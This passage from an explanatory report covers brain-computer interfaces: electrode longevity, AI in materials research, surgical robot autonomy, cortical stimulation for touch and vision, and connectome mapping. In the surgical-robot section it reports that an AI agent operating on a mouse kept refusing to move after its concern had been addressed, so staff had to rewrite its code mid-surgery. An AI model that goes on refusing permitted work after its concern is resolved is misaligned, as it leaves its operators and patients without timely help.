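More flexible electrodes seem to avoid much of this. He and colleagues describe ultrathin mesh probes, developed in C. M. Lieber's laboratory, that researchers inject through a syringe. In rodents the probes caused little scarring and recorded reliably from single neurons for several months. Their shape helps a great deal, because the stiffness of a flat strip against bending is

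$$K = \frac{E\,w\,t^3}{12}$$

where *E* is the stiffness of the material, *w* the width of the strip and *t* its thickness. Making a strip ten times thinner therefore makes it a thousand times easier to bend, with no new material at all. The drawback is that very soft probes are difficult to insert, position and wire up. An AI looking for better electrodes would have to consider shapes and surgical methods as well as substances.

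### How long implants have lasted in people

The best human evidence on how long electrodes last comes from the BrainGate trials in the United States, which use the Utah array, a small grid of stiff silicon spikes. In *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 arrays that recorded for 2.8 years on average and up to 7.6 years.

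The arrays lasted better than one might expect from the biology. On average, 41% of electrodes recorded spikes in the first three months and 34% in the last three. Researchers could test 14 of the arrays for decoding, and 11 of those gave useful movement signals throughout. The average quality of those signals rose slightly.

One reason is that signal quality grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling adds about the same amount. By that rule, a fall from 41% to 34% lowers signal quality by only about a quarter of what a doubling adds. Decoders can also use faint activity that doesn't produce clear spikes.

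The arrays varied widely in performance. Three lost much of their signal within a year, one of them after the participant knocked the connector on her head against her headboard. Typical arrays achieved about a third of the signal quality that people without paralysis get from a computer mouse, while the best nearly matched it. Hahn and colleagues don't know why the arrays differed so much, and they calculate that some of the weaker ones would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes to catch up. Finding the cause might help more than a new material would. AI could look for it in the data if surgeons and manufacturers record enough about each implant.

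Electrodes that stimulate the brain have also stayed in people for years. *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans* covers five people with spinal cord injuries who had electrode arrays in their brains for 2 to 10 years to restore touch.

Neuralink's first implant had problems much sooner, for a mechanical reason. About a month after Noland Arbaugh's operation, 85% of the implant's 64 threads had moved out of position, he told Scientific American in *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*. His brain had shifted inside his skull by up to three times as much as the company expected, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*.

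Arbaugh's cursor speed fell from about 8 bits per second to about 2. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) shows that it returned to about 8 after the company made its software more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons. If the displaced threads recorded nothing, he regained that speed with only about 150 of his 1,024 electrodes. For a time, though, he had to select things by holding the cursor still for 0.3 seconds instead of clicking.

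During the second participant's surgery, Neuralink reduced the brain's movement and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain. About a month later, it had seen no retraction, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on that operation. But Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 39% of his electrodes were working.

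Neuralink could respond to the loose threads within months because the fault appeared within weeks. If scarring or failing insulation takes five years to ruin an implant, engineers have to wait five years to see the problem and another five to be sure they have fixed it.

Newer designs have been tested for less time. Paradromics (2026) announced in October that its electrodes had recorded stably for more than four years in two sheep, and that its full implant had done so for nearly two years in six more. These results are encouraging, though they come from the company and cover few animals. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) adds that stable recording in sheep is a different measure from lasting benefit to people.

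### What AI has done for materials research

AI tools for materials research usually work in a loop. A model trained on known materials predicts the properties of new ones, and a search program uses the predictions to choose the most promising. Robots make and measure these candidates. The results go back into the model, which helps choose the next batch.

In 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a neural network that had predicted about 2.2 million new crystals and rated around 380,000 of them as stable. The following year, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri objected that they found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

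The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory carries out the practical half of the loop, using robots that mix powders, bake them and identify what has formed with X-rays. Axios' *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* (2024) says that A-Lab researchers and DeepMind reported more than 40 new materials in 2023, and that another team soon questioned the result. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that critics doubted that the materials were new or that the data supported the claims, and that the journal later corrected the paper.

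Autonomous laboratories have become more capable since then. Five of them around the world worked together to find 21 candidate materials for a type of laser. By mid-2026 the A-Lab was running experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, though a jammed rack could still stop it overnight until a graduate student logged in to help. An OpenAI agent connected to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing proteins by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

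It is harder to say how much AI has sped up materials research as a whole. A widely quoted 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student claimed large gains, but MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data. Forecasts that rely on the paper need other evidence.

### Optimising what is easy to measure

AI can improve a material fastest when a robot can measure the desired property straight away. At Argonne National Laboratory, for example, a robotic system called Polybot adjusted how it made PEDOT:PSS films to give them high conductivity and few defects. Researchers also use this conducting polymer to coat neural electrodes.

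Impedance, which is how strongly an electrode resists alternating current, is also quick to measure. Lower impedance usually means less noise. Researchers developing coatings by conventional methods already rely on this measurement. *An in situ self-adaptive hydrogel coating enables seamless neural interfaces* (2026) describes a soft gel, made partly from okra, that lowered impedance by an amount that depended strongly on the gel's thickness. *Enzyme-free in situ polymerization of conductive polymers catalyzed by porous Au@Ag nanowires* (2025) reports an impedance of 2,600 ohms at 1,000 cycles per second for stretchable electrodes 0.05 mm across. An autonomous laboratory could probably improve on both recipes.

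It is unclear whether lower impedance would make an electrode last longer. In the BrainGate arrays, impedance rose sharply after surgery and then fell for years, as did the size of the spikes. Hahn and colleagues suspect that the insulation was breaking down. So falling impedance in an old implant may be a sign of damage, even though low impedance is a good sign in a new coating. Neither the rise nor the fall seemed to affect how well the arrays detected spikes or how well the decoders worked.

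There is no well-known example of an AI-designed coating that has kept electrodes recording for years in a living brain. Part of the difficulty is a lack of suitable data. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute, told Scientific American that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, worked because it had a large, carefully curated dataset. Electrode researchers have much patchier data. He et al. point out that many studies measure electrical performance and tissue damage at different times, and often in different animals, so it is hard to tell why a signal faded.

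### From ten thousand candidates to one

Suppose an AI screens 10,000 possible coatings in a day and picks 30, which robots make and measure in a week. Researchers then implant electrodes with all 30 coatings in animals and wait a year to see which still record well. One round takes 373 days. Making the first two steps 100 times as fast would save about eight days, or 2%.

Better AI could still save time by choosing better candidates. If each coating independently has a chance *p* of lasting, the chance that at least one of *n* coatings does is

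$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 30 coatings has a 2% chance of success, a round has about a 45% chance of finding one that works, and the search would take a little over two rounds on average. If a better model raised each coating's chance to 10%, the chance of success per round would rise to about 96%. That would save more than a year on average, far more than faster robots could, but the search would still take at least one full round.

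The estimate optimistically assumes that the coatings succeed or fail independently. If all 30 share a weakness, such as a layer that slowly peels off, they may fail together. Testing very different designs side by side would reduce this risk.

Animal tests can also underestimate how long electrodes will last in people. More than half of the BrainGate arrays kept recording spikes on at least a fifth of their electrodes over the first three years, compared with fewer than 15% in an earlier study of monkeys. The comparison somewhat favors the human arrays because it excludes them once their recordings had ended, but the gap is large. A laboratory that relied on monkey tests might have rejected a design that works for years in people.

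### What a faster test would change

A two-week test that predicted long-term survival would shorten each round to 22 days. Researchers could then run 16 rounds in a year instead of one, and the AI would learn from each. The best coating would still need a year of trials in animals and then years of trials in people, but it would enter them after 16 rounds of improvement.

The obvious fast test uses living cells in a dish. Dish tests usually measure whether cells survive, stick to the material or release inflammatory signals over a short period. Materials that do well in these tests often disappoint in the brain, where blood vessels break, immune cells arrive from elsewhere and the electrode keeps moving (He et al.). Lab-grown tissue with blood vessels and some artificial movement might better predict how a material will perform in the brain. AI could help design this tissue and find early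 warning signs in images of it.

Early signs in a living brain might work better, but they can also mislead. In *On-demand electrically controlled melatonin release from PEDOT/SNP composite*, researchers tested electrodes that release the hormone melatonin to calm inflammation. After a month, a marker of astrocyte scarring nearby was about 60% lower with one type of electrode and 26% lower with another. But these electrodes had no more neurons around them than electrodes without melatonin. An AI that judged coatings only by scarring would have rated this a great success, and over many rounds it could end up with coatings that prevent scars without keeping any more neurons alive.

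Someone therefore has to check the fast test against the slow one. The quickest way would be to run the fast test on electrodes whose long-term results are already known, such as the Utah array, and see whether it ranks them correctly. A few dozen designs with reliable records could be enough for a first check, which might take months instead of years. But even the first year in a person's brain isn't always a good guide to later years. One BrainGate array began recording spikes on more of its electrodes only after the first year.

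Results from earlier electrodes are also least useful for new kinds of material, like the one in Altman's forecast, because these may fail in new ways.

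## Surgical robots and the need for neurosurgeons

Anyone who gets an intracortical implant needs brain surgery. In Neuralink's operation, a robot already places the electrodes, which human hands can't do, and a neurosurgeon does most of the rest. The need for neurosurgeons would be a large obstacle if millions of people wanted to merge with AI, though it isn't much of one for a trial with 30 participants.

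### The operation, step by step

The table follows Neuralink's operation as Zou, Sehgal and Sundar (2025) describe it in *Neuralink*, a company profile for the research firm Contrary.

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and imaging | The candidate imagines moving a hand while an fMRI scanner locates the part of the motor cortex that controls it | Doctors and trial staff |
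| Opening the skull | A small cut in the scalp, then removal of a disc of bone | Neurosurgeon |
| Handling the dura | A cut through the tough membrane that covers the brain | Neurosurgeon, though in one recent operation the robot's needle went straight through it |
| Inserting electrodes | Software plans a route around the blood vessels, and a needle places 64 threads | Robot, in areas that the surgeon has outlined and under the surgeon's supervision |
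| Closing | Screws fix the implant into the hole in the skull, and the skin goes back over it | Neurosurgeon |
| Follow-up | Calibration, practice and medical checks | The participant, with an app and a clinical team |

Before an operation, Neuralink's engineers rehearse on skulls 3D-printed from medical scans and a gel brain with artificial blood vessels. Recovery is usually quick. Particle News reports that the first two patients in Toronto went home the morning after surgery. According to the hospital group UHN (2025), their trial is testing both the robot and the implant.

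Other companies depend on surgeons too. A University of Michigan neurosurgeon led the team that first placed Paradromics' implant in a person, according to Neurotech Reports.

### Neuralink's robot and its speed

Neuralink's threads are less than five thousandths of a millimetre thick and too soft for anyone to push into the brain by hand, so a robot called R1 inserts them. It stands on a granite base that weighs about a ton and damps vibration. Each thread ends in a tiny loop, which glows under violet light so that the robot's cameras can find it. A needle hooks the loop, carries the thread three or four millimetres into the cortex, and withdraws, leaving the thread in place.

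The robot used to take 17 seconds per thread, and Neuralink has designed a faster one that takes about 1.5 seconds, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. For 64 threads, that makes

$$64 \times 17\ \text{s} \approx 18\ \text{min} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 64 \times 1.5\ \text{s} \approx 1.6\ \text{min}$$

The new robot is eleven times as fast as the old one but saves only about 16 minutes. If the operation takes three hours, insertion with the old robot takes up 18 minutes of that, so even a robot that inserted instantly would leave the surgeon with two hours and 42 minutes of work.

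Speed will matter more for denser implants. Neuralink wants to go from about 1,000 channels to 16,000. That would require 1,000 threads if each thread still had 16 electrodes. The old robot would take 4.7 hours to insert them, and the new one would take 25 minutes.

### What Neuralink has automated so far

Musk announced that Neuralink would move to an "almost entirely automated surgical procedure" in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Wants To Make Neuralink Surgeries Fully Automated This 2026*. The threads would pass through the dura, so the surgeon would no longer have to cut it open.

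Neuralink first implanted its device while leaving the dura intact in May 2026, at Toronto Western Hospital. Wexler reports in *Neuralink tests brain implant approach that leaves protective layer intact* that the engineers made the needles slightly thicker so they wouldn't bend or break, and ran hundreds of experiments on artificial dura beforehand. The participant was moving a cursor within an hour of the operation.

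The harder problem was seeing through the dura, because it hides the blood vessels that the needle must avoid. Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure* describes a fluorescent dye that makes flowing blood visible and a system that uses light to measure the distance to the brain's surface as it pulses beneath the dura.

This removes one of the most delicate manual steps. The company expects it to make surgery safer and easier to repeat, but one successful operation isn't enough to confirm that. A surgeon still has to cut a hole in the skull and close up afterwards, so the procedure is some way from being almost entirely automated.

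### Levels of surgical autonomy

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots in American regulatory records from 2015 to 2023 and sorted them on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | The da Vinci system |
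| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with very little human involvement | 0 | None |
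| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 | None |

All the robots for neurosurgery were at level 1. Neuralink's robot isn't on the list because it is still in trials. Its insertion step looks most like level 3, since the software works out where each thread should go and the surgeon watches. The operation as a whole is much less autonomous.

Surgeons disagree on how to apply such scales. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery and radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. In all three, a person approves a plan and the machine carries it out.

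These examples show that patients and regulators will accept a machine that operates by itself if the target stays still and the plan rarely has to change. Bone meets both conditions, so robots could plausibly open the skull by themselves before they can handle complications underneath it.

### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

Robots that follow a fixed plan do badly with soft tissue, which stretches and looks different in every patient. In *SRT-H*, a 2025 study in *Science Robotics*, Kim, Chen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and its partners trained a robot to cope with this by imitating people.

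Their system has two parts. A high-level model monitors the operation and gives instructions in ordinary language, either for the next task or to correct a mistake. A low-level model turns each instruction into movements of the robot's arms. If a clip misses the duct, the high-level model can issue a correction instead of continuing with the plan.

The researchers tested the robot on one part of gallbladder removal, the 17-task sequence of clipping and cutting a duct and an artery. It completed the sequence without human intervention on all eight gallbladders from dead pigs that it hadn't seen before. It was as precise as an expert surgeon but slower, according to *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*. It also coped when the researchers changed its starting position and used dyes that looked like blood, according to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons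 Are Coming*.

Learning this didn't take an enormous amount of data. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same 17 tasks, contains about 20 hours of demonstrations on 34 pig organs, including deliberate recoveries from mistakes. Neurosurgeons open skulls for many reasons besides implants, so in principle they could supply far more than 20 hours of examples.

### From dead organs to living animals

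Surgery on a living animal is harder than surgery on a dead organ, which doesn't breathe, move or bleed. Johns Hopkins researchers had already used an earlier robot, STAR, to operate on a live pig in 2022, but STAR relied on hand-engineered planning and markers. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a robot that had learned from examples grasped and pulled back the bowel of living pigs while a surgeon worked beside it.

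Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, went further and had a robot remove the appendix from living rabbits. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, a little over two hours of surgery. The robot then operated on four other rabbits, using an instrument that cuts with electric current.

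The robot completed three of the four operations in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm that had started in an awkward position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were healthy a week later.

But the surgeon had to press a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. The software meant to identify the phase from video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. Practice on dead rabbits also helped little once the robot had enough data from live ones. A robot for brain surgery would probably also need recordings of operations on living brains.

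The closest thing to an AI brain surgeon so far has operated on mice. In October 2026, the startup Exin Therapeutics had an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 operate on a mouse with epilepsy using a motorised surgical rig. APPSO's *Claude给活鼠做了场脑部手术，Opus 5.5却不肯动手* (2026) reports that the agent chose one of 19 gene therapies, averaged the target's coordinates from three papers, and injected 250 nanolitres into the brain over five minutes while checking camera images for bleeding.

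When the startup Exin had an AI agent operate on a mouse with epilepsy, people opened the skull, stitched the wound and had to approve every irreversible step (IT之家's *让AI自己做脑部手术，初创公司成功让智能体给小鼠治疗癫痫* (2026)). The mouse recovered well, but Exin hadn't yet measured whether it had fewer seizures (EconoTimes' *Exin Compares Three AI-Guided Gene-Therapy Procedures in Mice* (2026)).

Nobody has tested this kind of AI in patient trials, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026. Surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robots that made headlines in July for operating without a doctor in the room (Curl, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*).

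### What brain surgery without a surgeon would need

Eight successes out of eight say little about rare accidents. If a robot completes *n* operations without a particular complication, the highest rate that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well when *n* is large, but for the eight gallbladders, the exact formula gives a failure rate of up to 31%. Thirty implant operations without a serious bleed would rule out only rates above about 10%. To show that fewer than one operation in 1,000 leads to a serious bleed, a company would need about 3,000 operations without one. Healthy people would probably want at least that much reassurance.

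Supervised operations can provide much of this evidence, because hitting a blood vessel with a needle counts as an error even when a surgeon is watching. They provide less evidence about whether the robot could handle the bleeding, since the surgeon would take over. Developers could train the robot for this on animals and in simulation, but they couldn't judge it by how closely it imitates recordings of surgeons. When Yee and colleagues made more of their vision model trainable, it predicted the surgeon's movements slightly better, but the share of simulated operations with a safety violation rose from 6% to 69%.

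A robot also can't always make an operation safe by stopping. In Exin's experiment, a fault after a lost connection put the needle's target 34 millimetres outside the safe range. The agent rightly refused to move. It kept refusing after the team reset the rig's zero point, so people had to change the code by hand while the mouse was under anaesthetic. If a patient were bleeding, somebody would have to take over within minutes.

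Greater autonomy also complicates liability. Lee and colleagues explain that with today's level 2 and level 3 robots, the surgeon reviews the plan, decides what the machine may do, and remains responsible. Holding the surgeon responsible would be hard to defend at level 4, because the surgeon might not be watching. Regulators might also put level 4 robots in the highest risk class, which requires much more evidence. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery, argues that every automated function should have a handover plan and an accountable supervisor. For a brain implant, that supervisor would presumably be a neurosurgeon.

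### How many implants one surgeon could cover

Suppose a surgeon spends *H* hours a year on implants, each operation occupies a room for *d* hours, and the surgeon can supervise *k* rooms at once. The number of implants per year is

$$N = \frac{Hk}{d}$$

The estimates below are based on 1,600 hours a year, or 200 eight-hour days. An operation takes four hours, including an hour to prepare the room and the patient. At level 2, the robot saves half an hour, but the surgeon still has to stay. The number of rooms at levels 3 and 4 is a guess.

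| Level of the whole operation | Rooms per surgeon | Hours per operation | Implants per surgeon per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 | about 460 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 800 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2,400 |
| 5 | No surgeon needed | 4 | No limit from surgeons |

At level 1, one surgeon would need three weeks to do the roughly 30 operations that Neuralink has done. Musk once suggested the company could pass 1,000 patients by 2026, which would have required only two and a half surgeons working full time for a year. A shortage of surgeons therefore doesn't explain why Neuralink has so few patients.

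The number of surgeons becomes a limit at the scale that merging would require. A million implants a year would take 2,500 surgeons doing only this work at level 1, and about 420 at level 4. Implanting a billion people over ten years would take 250,000 surgeons at level 1 and about 42,000 at level 4.

Implants would also need replacing. Neuralink's accelerated ageing tests suggested in 2024 that its implant would stay intact for about ten years. If ten million people had one, replacing each implant every ten years would take another million operations a year. The company hopes to separate the electronics from the threads, so that a surgeon could upgrade an implant without disturbing the brain.

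Whether one surgeon can safely cover six rooms depends on how often the robots need help. If 5% of operations need the surgeon for an hour, the surgeon will get 120 calls a year, and about seven will come while they are busy in another room. If only 0.5% of operations need help, such a clash will happen about once in 13 years. Making the robots ten times as reliable reduces clashes a hundredfold, so better AI could multiply the number of operations each surgeon can cover long before it replaces surgeons altogether.

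### Going in through a blood vessel

Synchron's implant can be placed without opening the skull. A doctor feeds a thin tube into a vein in the neck, steers it up to a large vein beside the motor cortex, and releases a mesh of electrodes that expands against the vein's wall. Doctors who already treat strokes and aneurysms from inside the blood vessels have the skills for this, so the procedure doesn't depend on neurosurgeons alone.

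Implanting a brain interface through a blood vessel may also be easier to automate. Lee and colleagues' list includes CorPath GRX, a level 2 robot for procedures inside blood vessels. A doctor controls it with a joystick from a separate workstation, and some of its movements are automated. No neurosurgical robot on the list reached level 2. The operation still carries risks, such as a clot in the vein.

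The drawback is a much weaker signal. The wall of the vein and other tissue separate the electrodes from the neurons, so the electrodes record the blended activity of many cells. At Angle's estimate of less than one bit per second, a user would need more than 11 seconds to convey what Neuralink's fastest participant conveys in one. The mesh also needs a wide enough vein, which rules out much of the brain. That could be a worthwhile tradeoff for someone with paralysis who wants to send messages without having their skull opened, but it gives an AI very little information about a person's thinking.

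## Mapping the brain and learning to write information into it

Decoders, headsets and recording electrodes all carry information out of the brain. A two-way exchange with an AI also requires sending information in, so a device has to produce a pattern of activity that the brain interprets as meaningful.

Reading is easier partly because the brain has already turned a vague idea into particular words, and the words into movements, by the time a device picks it up. The MIT essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* points out that speech decoders pick up a command at the last stage before it reaches the muscles. A device that writes must either start with raw sensation or directly set the neurons that represent an idea. So far, researchers have succeeded mostly with raw sensation.

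A decoder can also work from recordings of only a hundred neurons if their activity roughly predicts that of thousands of others. But stimulating those hundred neurons doesn't make the others behave as they would naturally.

### Artificial touch

Hughes, Flesher and colleagues (2021) studied touch implants with two arrays of 32 electrodes in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the hand. UPMC reports that in the five people who have had such implants for years, pulses of current felt like touches on their own hands, and the feelings stayed in the same places. By the end of Hughes and colleagues' study, an average of 64% of the electrodes could still produce a sensation, although the current needed rose by about 3.5 microamperes a year.

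These sensations are useful but crude. People describe them as pressure, tapping or tingling. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether stimulation could convey more by letting three paralysed men design their own sensations. On a tablet, each man touched a picture of a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast or a key, and adjusted four stimulation settings until it felt right. One said the cat had a "smooth silkiness" and even some warmth.

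The researchers then replayed the stimulation without the pictures. The three men picked the right object 36%, 37% and 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. By Wolpaw's formula, 37% accuracy with five choices conveys about 0.11 bits per object. Two of the men did better at telling hard objects from soft ones, at 66% and 81%. But when the researchers replayed some of the sensations weeks later, none of the men recognised the objects better than chance.

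The man who scored 22% had been very satisfied with his sensations, and he rated them differently when he could see a picture. His expectations probably supplied much of the meaning, the way a language model supplies words that a weak brain signal doesn't contain.

Using several electrodes together improves artificial touch. Blackrock Neurotech, which makes the arrays, estimates that touch from a single electrode is about a tenth as good as natural touch. UChicago Medicine's *Fine-tuned brain-computer interface makes prosthetic limbs feel more real* explains that neighbouring electrodes produce overlapping sensations rather than separate patches. Researchers have used this overlap by activating the electrodes in sequence. Medical Design Briefs reports that participants then felt edges and movement across the skin, and could sometimes identify letters traced on the hand.

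Brain stimulation through implants has a good safety record, but only at low daily doses. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* reports 623 hours of stimulation over 27 years of implant time, an average of less than four minutes a day. According to the review, this doesn't establish a safe level for continuous use or for other parts of the brain. An AI that took part in someone's thinking might need to stimulate the brain for most of the day.

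### Points of light

Stimulating the visual cortex can make people see spots of light called phosphenes. The table shows the main vision implants. Most of its figures come from *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*.

| Implant | Location | Electrodes or pixels | People implanted | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Surface of the visual cortex | 60 | 6 | Users could locate fist-sized targets and detect moving bars |
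| CORTIVIS | Inside the visual cortex | 96 or 100 | 4 | One woman recognised the letters I, L, C, V and O |
| ICVP | Inside the visual cortex | 400, 512 and 544 | 3 | With a camera, a user could tell which way someone was walking |
| Gennaris | Inside the visual cortex | Up to 473 | None reported | Three months of stimulation did no visible harm to sheep |
| Blindsight | Inside the visual cortex | 1,680 channels on its chip | None reported | Monkeys looked towards virtual targets in over two-thirds of trials |
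| PRIMA | Under the retina | 378 | 38 | 84% of users could read letters, numbers or words at home |

Illinois Tech announced that the third person to receive the ICVP had surgery in May 2026. The implant's developers compare the vision it provides to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander, according to *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026). Users can't recognise faces, read or give up their canes.

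Neuralink's Blindsight is behind schedule. In June 2025, Musk promised the first human implant in 6 to 12 months, but Neuralink had announced none by October 2026, according to AI Shift News. In early December he again said the implant was close, according to *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (Delgado, 2026).

Adding electrodes won't automatically produce a picture. When several fire at once, people usually can't make out a shape, although engineers once hoped that phosphenes would combine like the pixels of a screen. Tracing the shape works better. When researchers stimulated five electrodes in a carefully timed sequence, Orion users could identify seven letter shapes, much as someone might recognise a letter drawn on their palm.

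Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, explain why phosphenes are so coarse. They simulated the primary visual cortex and checked the results against decades of reports from patients. Each neuron there responds to a small region of the visual field, called its receptive field. In their model its length, in degrees, is

$$\sigma = 0.16 + 0.08E$$

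where *E* is the distance from the centre of gaze. At ten degrees from the centre it is about one degree, twice the width of the full moon. An electrode that activates a clump of neurons produces a spot at least about as large as their receptive fields, so shrinking the electrode eventually stops helping.

People can see details much finer than this because the brain compares the responses of many neurons with different receptive fields. To produce one sharp point of light, a device would have to stimulate hundreds or thousands of neurons, each by the right amount. Fine and Boynton therefore expect the organisation of the cortex, rather than the engineering, to limit these implants for the foreseeable future. In the CORTIVIS trial, electrodes only 0.4 mm apart produced separate spots, which seems to fit poorly with their model, though early ICVP tests suggested that spots from electrodes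 this close blur together.

PRIMA provides much better vision with fewer pixels. It sits under the retina and stimulates cells near the start of the visual pathway, so the rest of the eye and brain can process the signal in the usual way. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp got clearance to sell it in Europe in July 2026. Its success suggests that information is easiest to write in as early in the pathway as possible. For a healthy person, that means through the eye itself, which already takes in information from screens.

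Stimulating the cortex can also cause seizures. Researchers interviewed the families of 12 of 16 people who had received visual cortex implants, and the stimulation had caused generalised seizures in three of those 12 people.

### How AI maps a brain

To do better than spots and tingles, engineers need to know what the neurons around an electrode do and which others they affect. A connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of brain and the connections between them, supplies part of this. Making one takes several steps:

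1. Technicians preserve the tissue, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices far thinner than a hair.
2. Electron microscopes photograph every slice. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) puts the number of images for the fruit fly connectome at 21 million.
3. Software aligns the images into a 3D block.
4. A neural network traces each neuron from slice to slice, and another finds the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to the next.
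5. People proofread the result. They split neurons that the software has wrongly joined and reconnect branches that it has cut off.

AI has made the fourth step much faster. Researchers needed more than ten years to map the 302 neurons of a small worm by hand, and published the map in 1986. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. At the worm team's pace, mapping that many neurons would have taken over 4,000 years. Proofreading the fly map took about 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

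In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The map includes more than 200,000 cells, about 84,000 of which are neurons, and about half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had also recorded around 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare wiring with activity. Software traced the entire block, but people had fully proofread only a small share of the neurons by publication.

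Newer work has extended the fly map to the nerve cord, which works roughly like our spinal cord. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers about 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Google helped to map it (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is*).

The estimates below for mapping a whole mouse or human brain scale up from the mouse sample, which took one group of microscopes about six months to image and produced roughly two petabytes of data. They assume half an hour of proofreading per neuron, as in the fly.

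| | Neurons | Volume | Imaging with the same microscopes | Image data | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS sample | 84,000 | 1 mm³ | 6 months | 2 petabytes | 20 person-years |
| Mouse brain | 70 million | 500 mm³ | 250 years | 1,000 petabytes | 17,000 person-years |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ | 600,000 years | 2.4 million petabytes | 20 million person-years |

At $50,000 per person-year, proofreading would cost around $800 million for a mouse brain and $1 trillion for a human brain. Those figures are probably too low, because mouse and human neurons have much longer branches than fly neurons, which leaves more places for mistakes.

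Better AI could greatly reduce this cost. If software removed 99% of the proofreading, the bill would fall to about $8 million for a mouse brain and $10 billion for a human brain. But the tissue would still need slicing and photographing. Imaging a mouse brain over ten years would take 25 times as many microscopes as MICrONS used, which a large project could afford. Imaging a human brain in the same time would take 60,000 times as many as MICrONS used. Faster microscopes could lower these numbers, and robots could make the microscopes cheaper to build, so the obstacle is industrial scale rather than the time biological processes take.

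### Models that predict what neurons will do

A connectome shows which neurons connect, while a predictive model estimates how they will respond. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, a 2025 study in *Nature*, trained a neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. The model needed little data to adapt to a new mouse. It also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which are quite unlike natural videos, and it could predict cell types and some of the connections in the MICrONS map.

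Researchers can run such a model backwards to design a stimulus for a chosen neuron. They start with a random image and have the program change its pixels step by step to increase the neuron's predicted response. The result is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert \le c} f_i(x)$$

where *x* is the image, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the model's prediction for neuron *i*, and *c* limits the contrast. Then they show the image to the animal. In experiments with mice and monkeys published in 2019, images made this way drove the chosen neurons harder than ordinary pictures did.

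This is control of a kind, but the information still enters through the eyes. For an implant, a program would have to choose a pattern of electrical pulses *s* instead:

$$s^* = \arg\min_s \lVert g(s) - r^*\rVert^2$$

Here *g* predicts the activity the pulses will cause, and *r\** is the activity the device should produce. AI could become very good at learning *g*, because every pulse is an experiment with a measurable result. The CORTIVIS team has shown that electrodes that record as well as stimulate can help. In two volunteers, activity in the visual cortex predicted whether they would see a phosphene and how bright it would be.

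Simulators speed this up. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation for the differentiable optimization* describes one that lets a machine-learning program try out stimulation patterns on virtual patients. *Percept-Aware Surgical Planning for Visual Cortical Prostheses with Vascular Avoidance* (2026) uses similar predictions to decide where surgeons should put the electrodes. AI could plausibly make vision implants much better this way without new hardware, though Fine and Boynton's limit would still apply unless the electrodes could reach individual neurons.

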